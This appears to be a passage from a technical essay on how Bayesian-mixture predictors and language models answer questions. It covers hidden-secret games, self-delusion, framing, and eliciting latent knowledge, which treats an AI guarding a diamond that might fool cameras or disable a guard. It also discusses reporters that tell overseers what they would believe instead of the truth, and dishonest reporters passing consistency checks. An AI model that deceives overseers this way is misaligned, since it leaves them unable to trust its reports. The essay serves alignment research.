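Regenerating a reply amounts to a test, which Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran systematically in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They had language models host the word-guessing game Hangman, or play a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. All five candidates fit the conversation so far, and one was the revealed secret. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the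 other four, without having leaked the secret earlier.

Four models that saw only the public conversation passed between 2% and 26% of the time. An ideal mixture would pass only about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴) if the five candidates were equally likely and nothing else was possible, because it would confirm the revealed secret with probability 0.2 and reject each of the other four with probability 0.8. The low scores therefore don't show that the models reason badly, although some of their errors, such as leaking the secret, have other causes.

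Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a system whose only input is the public conversation cannot both leave its secret open and guarantee answers that match a secret fixed in advance. If two secrets fit the conversation so far, some question has a different right answer for each, but the system's probabilities for its reply are the same in both cases because its input is the same. A mixture can still play a single game consistently, and only a second branch reveals that it hadn't settled on a secret.

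The remedy is to write the secret down. Shanahan and colleagues suggested a hidden monologue in which the chatbot records its object. When Baldelli and colleagues gave the models a private notebook and made them update it at every turn, the best version passed 76% to 100% of the Hangman tests. Results for the simulated patient ranged from 18% to 96%. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) also stores the secret outside the model, and points out that the problem affects negotiations in which one side keeps its lowest price private.

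In a game, leaving the secret undecided does little harm, since each conversation looks right. It becomes a problem when someone relies on a secret having been chosen. For example, a teacher might restart a practice case from the middle to show where a student went wrong, and find that the patient now has a different illness.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Conditioning on its own answers keeps a mixture consistent, but can also make it confident without evidence. Suppose a predictor assigns probability 2/3 to Ann having come to the meeting, then randomly samples the answer that she came. The probability is still 2/3, because the draw is not evidence about Ann. A predictor that treats its own answer like a witness's statement will become certain that she came.

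Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

Suppose the model now chooses a box without any information about where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did. But once it has picked box 1, it treats the choice as the expert's and predicts with certainty that the prize is there, even though the box contains a frog half the time.

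The model's inference would be correct if it were watching the expert. The error is in using the same inference when the choice didn't depend on where the prize was. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. The two ways of updating are

watching someone who knows θ: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

acting without knowing θ: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen that action. The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causation and means that something outside the usual process set the action. The predictor can still learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

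Whether a model treats its own actions as the expert's matters even when feedback is available. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model copying the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best by three. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double despite the loss.

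In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show for this method, the model mostly pulled a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In all three runs with the corrected method, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

Language models can make the same mistake with text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. The name is then in the context, where it looks like it was written by someone who knew the answer, so the model may treat Maxwell as the author in everything that follows.

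The correction can leave the predictor's answers inconsistent with each other. If the predictor in the meeting example doesn't treat its own answers as evidence, its weights stay the same, and it in effect draws a new world for each question. Its answers in one conversation then fit none of the three worlds 15 times out of 27, just as they did in separate conversations. To stay consistent without treating its own answers as evidence about the world, a predictor has to keep track of what it has said separately from what it has learned.

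Douglas and colleagues show that a similar confusion can arise about the source. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because most of them choose a heart later. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It would always choose two more diamonds after that, but its forecast for an opening diamond is based on players who are worse than it is.

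Retraining the model on its own games corrects this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, as the odds double each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining also eliminates the delusions about hidden facts, but Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data will only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because Douglas and colleagues include the outcomes of the model's choices in the training data. The model can learn that its guesses win half the time from a record of the boxes it chose and what was in them, but it can't learn who wrote the paper from its own text naming Maxwell as the author.

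The problem is also small when the rest of the context settles the hidden fact. If the paper's title page is in the context, the model doesn't need to guess the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the worst results when the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

### What a question gives away

The wording of a question can contain information about its subject as well as its source. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, discuss experiments in which people allocated more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read its failure rate, although either figure implies the other. Psychologists usually treat this as irrational, but Sher and McKenzie argue that the two descriptions convey different information despite being logically equivalent, because speakers tend to mention a success rate when a team is generally impressive.

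For example, suppose half of all teams are impressive, and speakers mention the success rate for 80% of the impressive ones and 30% of the rest, and otherwise mention the failure rate. A listener who hears a success rate should raise the probability that the team is impressive from 50% to 73%, and one who hears a failure rate should lower it to 22%. This inference is correct if the speaker knew the team and chose the words freely, but not if a researcher chose the wording by tossing a coin, as happens in many experiments. Participants may have no way of knowing that the wording was random.

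Recent experiments support the idea that people respond to what a speaker implies. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and others read the reverse. All the participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't cite the key sentences as an influence, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did, 51% and 29% chose boys. People who chose the group presented as the standard averaged 80% on a separate test of understanding what speakers imply, while the others averaged 70%.

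These readers may have been right about the writer, since someone who writes that girls are as good as boys at math may well think of boys as better. They may still have been wrong about the children, because the writer's belief is weak evidence about ability unless the writer has good grounds for it.

A true statement can carry information beyond its content. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses the puzzle of three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says b. Because only a and c could still survive, a's chance of survival may seem to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

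Whether hearing b raises a's chance of survival depends on how the jailer chooses a name. If c is to be spared, the jailer has to say b. If a is to be spared, the jailer can say either b or c. A jailer who tosses a coin to choose between them says b half as often when a is to be spared as when c is, so a's chance of survival stays at 1/3. If the jailer says b whenever possible, hearing b raises a's chance to 1/2, but hearing c would mean that a is certain to die.

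Grünwald and Halpern show that one can ignore how a statement came about exactly when the probability of hearing it is the same in every possible world where it is true. In the prisoners' case, the jailer would have to be certain to say b whenever a is to be spared, and also certain to say c. He can't do both, so the simple calculation can't be right for both names. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather infrequently.

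Sometimes you can infer the answer to a question from the fact that someone asks it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040, and who must already know the answer to grade the forecast. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure it was no. Researchers create the same situation when they test forecasting systems only on old questions with known answers. A 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could have a known answer by 2025 only if that answer was no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026.

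Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and at least 10% in another required no forecasting for this reason. In a third test set, they judged that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

If the context makes clear that a question comes from such a test, a predictor should use this information. But its score then overstates how well it forecasts, and the same inference would be wrong for a question from an ordinary user who doesn't know the answer.

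### Averaging over contexts

One test for changes that no evidence could justify is to average the predictor's answers over all the contexts that might have come up, weighting each answer by the probability the predictor gave its context beforehand. By the martingale property, this average must equal the answer the predictor gave before seeing any of these contexts. In the wet-hair example, the two wordings are equally likely, and the average of 12.5% and 72.5% is the original 42.5%.

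The average of the answers has to be weighted by how probable each wording is. If the forum used clinical wording half the time, clinical wording would have a probability of 0.7 overall. The answers would be 31.8% after clinical wording and 67.5% after chatty wording. Their plain average is 49.6%, but the weighted average is still 42.5%. A tester who averages over an equal number of prompts of each kind could wrongly conclude that a coherent predictor is incoherent.

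The simple calculation in the prisoners' puzzle fails the test. Prisoner a expects to hear either b or c and plans to raise the estimated chance of survival to 1/2 in both cases, so the average is 1/2, but the starting figure was 1/3. If the jailer avoids saying c, the correct answers are 1/2 after b, which the jailer says two-thirds of the time, and 0 after c. Their weighted average is 1/3, which matches the starting figure.

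A model can pass the test even if its change of answer was unjustified. In the example with the boxes, the model becomes certain of box 1 half the time and certain of box 2 half the time. Its certainty is baseless, but it passes because its average probability for each box is still one half. A tester can detect this fault only if they know that the context carries no information about the question. In that case, every answer must equal the original one, not just the average of the answers. A researcher who picks the wording by tossing a coin knows that the wording carries no information, and can treat any gap between the answers as an error about the world.

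*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the averaging test into a measurement that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It uses linear regression to check whether a language model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes after the model reasons or reads new evidence. For a coherent reasoner, the slope should be zero. If beliefs of 70% rise to 80% on average and beliefs of 30% fall to 20%, the slope is 0.5, which suggests that the model is entrenching its initial beliefs. The slope misses other faults. For example, a model that raised every belief by ten points would have a slope of zero but still fail the averaging test.

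When Falck and colleagues apply the averaging test to data the predictor generates, they keep the sequences short because small errors accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a 100-step sequence has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

Rare contexts are the hardest to check. Li and Teng show that a predictor can be very close to the ideal mixture overall and still be badly wrong after an unusual opening. If an opening has a probability of one in a million, replacing the predictor's next 1,000 forecasts of a bit with 50/50 forecasts raises its expected total log loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, so training would do little to correct the error. The averaging test would barely detect it either, since it gives that context a weight of one in a million.

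## How a mixture answers questions about facts nobody observes

In the meeting example, each possible world was labeled with whether Ann was there, but Solomonoff's hypotheses have no such labels. Each is a program that outputs observations, and nothing in its code has to be marked as a table, a disease or an intention. To get the predictor's probability that Ann was there, someone first has to work out which part of each program corresponds to her, then average the results.

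### Reading a fact off a program

Questions about the next observation don't raise this problem, because every program outputs observations in the same format. For a hidden fact X, each program i needs its own reading rule, which takes the program's internal state and returns yes or no. Write qᵢ(x) for the probability that program i, having output the data x, is in a state that its rule reads as yes. The mixture's answer is then

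P(X | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) qᵢ(x).

Solomonoff's theory supplies the weights but not the rules for reading an answer from each program. Such a rule is easy to write for some programs. If a program records what is at every point in space, a rule for "the diamond is in the vault" can check the points inside the vault for a diamond. But a program that predicts the camera's pixels from statistical patterns alone may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and someone then has to decide what to do with its share of the weight.

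The laws of probability don't help in choosing the rules, because the mixture's answers are coherent under any set of them. For example, someone could swap "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" in half of the programs, and the two probabilities would still add up to 100%.

### A diamond on camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery while people watch through a camera. A simplified version needs only two programs, one in which the diamond is on its pedestal and another in which a thief has taken it and hung a picture of the scene over the lens. Both programs predict the same footage, so, as with the two fever programs, no amount of footage can change the ratio of their weights.

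If the picture program is three bits longer, it has an eighth of the other program's weight, and the mixture gives the diamond an 8/9 (89%) chance of being there. On a universal machine that makes the picture program three bits shorter, the chance is 11%. Two people using these two machines would make the same forecasts of the footage but always disagree about how likely the diamond is to be there.

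The reading rule can matter just as much. A careless rule might count anything that makes the camera show a diamond as a diamond. Both programs would then count as a yes, and the mixture's answer would be 100%. Questions about the footage can't expose this mistake, because changing the rule doesn't change any forecast of the footage.

More sensors help only if the programs predict different readings from them. A second camera would show whether the diamond was still there, unless the thief had covered that lens too. A guard who goes to look is also a sensor, and Christiano and colleagues worry most about an AI that incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. They don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that runs their security system.

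### When two models must share a quantity

Reading rules would be less arbitrary if different models had to contain the same quantities. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which they do. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same observations, which they divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models may use completely different latents, but Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about them.

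The first is agreement on observables, which means that both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. The second is mediation. In each model, the latent Λ has to account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that they are independent once Λ is fixed:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, one batch of rolls of a die is evidence about another batch only because both are evidence about the die's bias.

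Alice wants a guarantee that she could compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses. She has one exactly when her latent also meets a condition called redundancy, which is that either part alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

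Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

No weaker condition gives the guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent has to be computable from whatever Bob chooses, it has to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

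The theorem still works if mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The two majorities will almost certainly match unless the bias is close to one half. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

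Many sets of observations have no natural latent. In the exact case, one exists only if a fixed rule links X₁ and X₂ and they are otherwise independent.

Hidden facts fit the definition of a natural latent especially badly, because redundancy requires the observations to reveal the latent. If the diamond has an 89% chance of being there given the footage, about half a bit of uncertainty remains. So "the diamond is there" is not a natural latent of the footage, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model contains it.

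Making thefts rare may not help much. Suppose the vault has two cameras, the diamond is in it on half of all days, and on one day in a million a thief takes the diamond and covers both lenses. Either camera's footage then leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so its presence is very nearly a natural latent. But "the cameras show a diamond" is exactly a natural latent. The two differ only when the thief comes, so a translation that confused them would be almost perfect on average but wrong about thefts, which are the cases that matter.

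### Two predictors in a bar

The theory also has a version for program lengths, which applies to predictors that look for short descriptions of their data. Imagine two Solomonoff predictors, a customer in a foreign bar and the bartender. The customer points to a stranger's drink and orders the same. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing on the menu and, after only these two examples, serves what the customer expected. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by color, the customer could have pointed to a blue drink and gotten a pink one.

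We can treat the data about each drink as a string of bits that a program produces from a shared part Λ and a part specific to that drink. Mediation now means that Λ and all the specific parts together are nearly the shortest description of the whole set of drinks. Λ must then contain anything that two or more drinks have in common, since otherwise the description would repeat it. Redundancy means that Λ and any one drink's specific part are nearly the shortest description of that drink alone, so Λ can't contain anything missing from some of the drinks.

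Suppose the customer finds a shared part Λ, the bartender finds Λ′, and both meet both conditions. A short program can then compute either from the other:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)).

Here ε and ε′ are how many bits longer the descriptions may be than the shortest possible ones, K(x) is the complexity of all the data about the drinks, and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". If there are several kinds of drink, both predictors look for a way to group them so that the drinks in each group have a shared part of this sort and different groups have nothing in common. There is at most one such grouping, so if it exists, both predictors find it.

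The result assumes that the customer and the bartender already divide the world into the same individual drinks, rely on the same background knowledge, and use the same universal machine or accept a larger error. Nothing guarantees that the shared parts exist. The result also concerns descriptions of nearly minimal length, but the shortest program can account for only a tiny fraction of a mixture's probability.

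### Models that almost agree

The hypotheses in a mixture rarely agree exactly on observables, and the guarantee is fragile when they agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits. Under one hypothesis the output copies the input, so the natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while under the other the output is independent of the input, so the natural latent is empty.

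Alice is almost sure of the first hypothesis and gives the second a probability of about 2^−50, and Bob does the reverse. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view, which is very little for a system of this size. Their latents are both natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

Alice and Bob can partly fix this problem if they build their latents by redrawing each part of the observations at random given the other part. The latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value of the latent implies about the observations differs by only about 100 bits on average. The bound extends to other cases, though it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

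One commenter on the counterexample replied that people with two incompatible theories keep both sets of concepts and a probability for each theory, rather than forming concepts halfway between them. This seems the right way to treat a Solomonoff mixture too, since the latents belong to the individual programs. Someone then has to translate each heavily weighted program separately.

Sometimes one concept works for every hypothesis. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, a latent that stays natural over a mixture however the weights change is also natural under each distribution in the mixture. The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Neither latent in the channel example meets the theorem's condition, because each stops being natural when the weight shifts to the other hypothesis.

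### What is true and what a person would say

Even with a correct reading rule for every program, someone still has to get the system to use those rules when it answers. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the vault's predictor and training the reporter this way. They describe two kinds of reporter that would get every training question right. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to the diamond and reports what they contain. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and reports that.

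Paul Christiano sets out the difference formally in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω be the footage, s′ a state of the world in the AI's model, s a state in the person's model, and c a map that translates the first kind of state into the second. The two ways of answering a question q are

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))),

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

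The first method infers the state in the AI's model and translates it into the person's model with the map c, which sends a real diamond to a real diamond and a covered lens to a covered lens. The second method, the human answer, infers the state directly in the person's model. It treats both cases as a real diamond because they look the same on camera.

Suppose the predictor also receives a log, unreadable to any person, of every motor in the vault. The log is 400 times more probable if a machine has hung a picture over the lens. That turns odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the diamond being there into 50 to 1 against.

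| Question | Read off the predictor's hypotheses | Predicted human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on its pedestal? | 2% | 99% |
| Is a picture covering the lens? | 98% | 1% |
| Will the camera show a diamond? | 100% | 100% |

Both columns are coherent, since the human column also comes from a Bayesian calculation, in the person's model. A predictor can therefore be perfectly coherent while giving the answers a person would give instead of the true ones. A simulator of actual people would also copy their inconsistencies, which might reveal that it is simulating them, but training it to be consistent could remove that clue.

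A mixture that has learned from text is in this position from the start. As the wet-hair example showed, it answers a question in words by forecasting what the source would write.

If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. If they make none, both reporters score perfectly, and the outcome may depend on which is simpler. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. A direct translator needs the map c, which may grow as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, for example if the predictor models the vault as atoms or fields instead of solid objects. If the concepts are different enough, the human simulator could be simpler. Christiano calls this argument shaky and leaves open the possibility that c is simple.

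Even the intended answer may not be good enough, because the map c throws away whatever the person has no concept for. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, the translated answer can include Alice's cough but not its cause. Christiano was originally very worried about this but now tentatively thinks it is manageable, because events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand.

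A reply titled *Core assumptions of ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the problem assumes the diamond is a natural concept for both the person and the predictor. Otherwise, there might be no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and the problem would have no solution. This seems right, but a shared concept may not be enough to separate the translator from the simulator. In the example with two cameras, the diamond was very nearly a natural latent, and "the cameras show a diamond" was a slightly better one.

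### Attempts to favor the honest reporter

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano proposed a way to make honest answering simpler to specify than predicting human answers. On questions that people get right, the honest answer and the predicted human answer are the same. If a learner has to make them agree, a rule for honest answers eliminates many possible models of people, so the learner needs fewer bits to specify the correct one. Honest answering would be simpler if this saved more bits than it takes to specify the honest rule. A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies numerous problems with the proposal and patches some of them. Whether the savings are large enough remains an open question.

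The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, each with a counterexample. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds with identical footage, since a human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without indicating which world was real.

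Another proposal was to penalize sudden jumps in the answers. In a series of thefts, a screen showing a fake scene goes up in front of the camera, faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth. But it is hard to define a small change. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change the list but greatly change the world it describes.

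Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters for inconsistencies between their answers about different scenes. They suspect that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass every consistency check people can apply. How hard this is might depend mostly on how people reason, so for a complex enough predictor it could be easier than translating honestly. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may still make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

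### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the value that is most probable under the AI's own model. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to see.

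The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. In that case, every AI that does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard simulates the evaluator. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

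The paper's title overstates this second theorem, which shows that such training can't guarantee honesty but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that look inside the AI or that reliably favor one kind of reporter over the other, as the earlier proposals tried to do. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to find a reading rule. Even then, what is true can still differ from what an evaluator would say.

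This definition of honesty has the odd consequence that a mixture's honest answers can contradict each other. In the meeting example, the most probable answers were that Ann came, that Bob came, and that they didn't both come, and all three count as honest. A system that simulated a person who was sure that both came would say yes to all three questions, so an overseer who judged only by consistency would prefer the simulator.

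## What consistency checks test, and what a mixture does to them

Even so, disagreement between a system's answers is sometimes the only sign of error that people can see. A consistency check tests for it by comparing answers to logically related questions, without using the correct answers.

### Checking without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the system's answers violate that relation. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

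The clearest failures came from chess. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who should win. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On 200,000 such boards, these changes shifted its rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

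Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's did so in 53%. GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule in 59% of cases. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

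### Ten checks and a price for inconsistency

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write logically related ones, and then put each question to the forecaster separately.

The table shows what each check requires and how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

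| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
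| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

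These correlations use a measure based on arbitrage, which means trading for a guaranteed profit. The measure treats the forecaster's probabilities as market prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The violation score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a probability p for a claim and q for its negation, it is

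V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If the forecaster gives 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation, the trader moves these to about 45% and 55% and earns about 0.01 whatever happens. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but they earn the trader 0.057, because the same error yields more profit near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions.

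### Whether one world model gives consistent answers

Using such checks for oversight depends on an argument with three steps:

1. A system with one model of the world gives consistent answers.
2. So inconsistent answers reveal an error or a lie.
3. And consistent answers are evidence of truth.

The first step doesn't always hold, because even a single hypothesis can produce contradictory answers if it includes chance. If a system treats a coin as fair and guesses the same flip in two separate conversations, its guesses will differ half the time.

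A mixture can pass all ten checks exactly, but it has to report probabilities, use the same evidence for every question, and recognize how the questions are related. Passing therefore doesn't show that a system relies on a single hypothesis.

Most of the checks only add or compare probabilities, and averaging preserves those relationships. The conditional checks also multiply, so a mixture passes them only if it reweights its hypotheses when it assumes that A is true. For the earlier coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.41. A system that didn't reweight after assuming a first head would get a product of 0.25 instead and fail with a score of 0.03. The conditional check tests whether a system updates its predictions when it assumes something, which may help explain why the check tracked accuracy so well.

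A mixture on fixed evidence passes the paraphrase check trivially, because two wordings of the same event are true in exactly the same possible worlds. The check is harder when each wording comes in a separate conversation, because the predictor's context then differs each time and passing requires context invariance. Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately, so all ten of their checks require the predictor both to be context-invariant and to obey the laws of probability, and a failure doesn't show which of the two is missing.

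Their second measure compares forecasters with a mixture. The mixture is an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Each simulation produces one definite world, so the reported probability is an average over many worlds. If this forecaster used the same simulations for every question, it would pass every check exactly. For example, the share of simulations in which an event happens and the share in which it does not happen would add up to 1.

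Paleka and colleagues instead assume that the forecaster runs separate simulations for each question, and they set the tolerance as if it ran 400. For an event with an even chance, the forecaster's probabilities for the event and its negation would typically add up to about 3.5 percentage points more or less than 100%, and the measure tolerates a gap of about nine. With one simulation per question, the forecaster would always answer 0% or 100%, so it would fail the negation check half the time, even though its world model was the same.

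### Whether inconsistency reveals an error or a lie

If a system states as fact two things that can't both be true, at least one of them is false. But two probability forecasts based on different evidence can disagree and both be right, so a mixture can fail a consistency check without making a mistake.

Suppose merger talks are equally likely to be going well or badly. The merger has an 80% chance of going through if the talks are going well and a 40% chance if they are going badly. When the talks are going well, 70% of the people who write about the merger ask whether it will go through, and the other 30% ask whether it will collapse. When the talks are going badly, these shares are reversed.

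Given the question "Will the merger go through?", a mixture assigns good talks a weight of 0.7, so its answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. Given "Will the merger collapse?" instead, it assigns good talks a weight of 0.3, so its answer is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 48%. The two answers add up to 116% and score 0.027, nearly three times the threshold for failure. But each is the best forecast for someone who has seen only that question.

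This defense is limited because, in the experiments by Paleka and colleagues, a language model negated the questions mechanically, so the choice of wording carried no information about the event. A predictor that treated the wording as informative was wrong about where the questions came from. However, a predictor that sees one question at a time may have no way of knowing how the questions were produced, and its mistake is different from having incoherent beliefs or hiding something.

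The bail decisions could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a predictor forecasts a court's decision without knowing whether the court is strict or lenient. The strict court grants bail to 20% of people charged with a minor offense and 10% of those charged with a serious one. The lenient court grants it to 90% and 80%. If the strict court hears 80% of the minor cases and the lenient court hears 80% of the serious ones, the predictor correctly gives a minor case a 34% chance of bail and a serious case 66%. It would be absurd to use these forecasts as recommendations, because they give the serious case a better chance of bail even though both courts grant bail more often for the minor offense.

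Sampling produces false alarms too. Suppose a mixture gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and samples a yes or no answer. If a tester asks about the claim in one conversation and its negation in another, the answers contradict each other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To measure the effect of such randomness in their forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations.

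They point out two more sources of false alarms. A supposed paraphrase may describe a slightly different event, and a forecast can influence what it predicts. For example, if a trusted forecaster says that a bank will probably collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and make it collapse. If the forecaster had said that the bank was safe, it might have survived. Either of two conflicting forecasts could therefore turn out to be correct if the forecaster published it.

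None of these excuses applies to the chess program, so its inconsistent ratings were real errors. Fluri and colleagues ran it without randomness, and rotating the board gave it no new evidence about who was winning.

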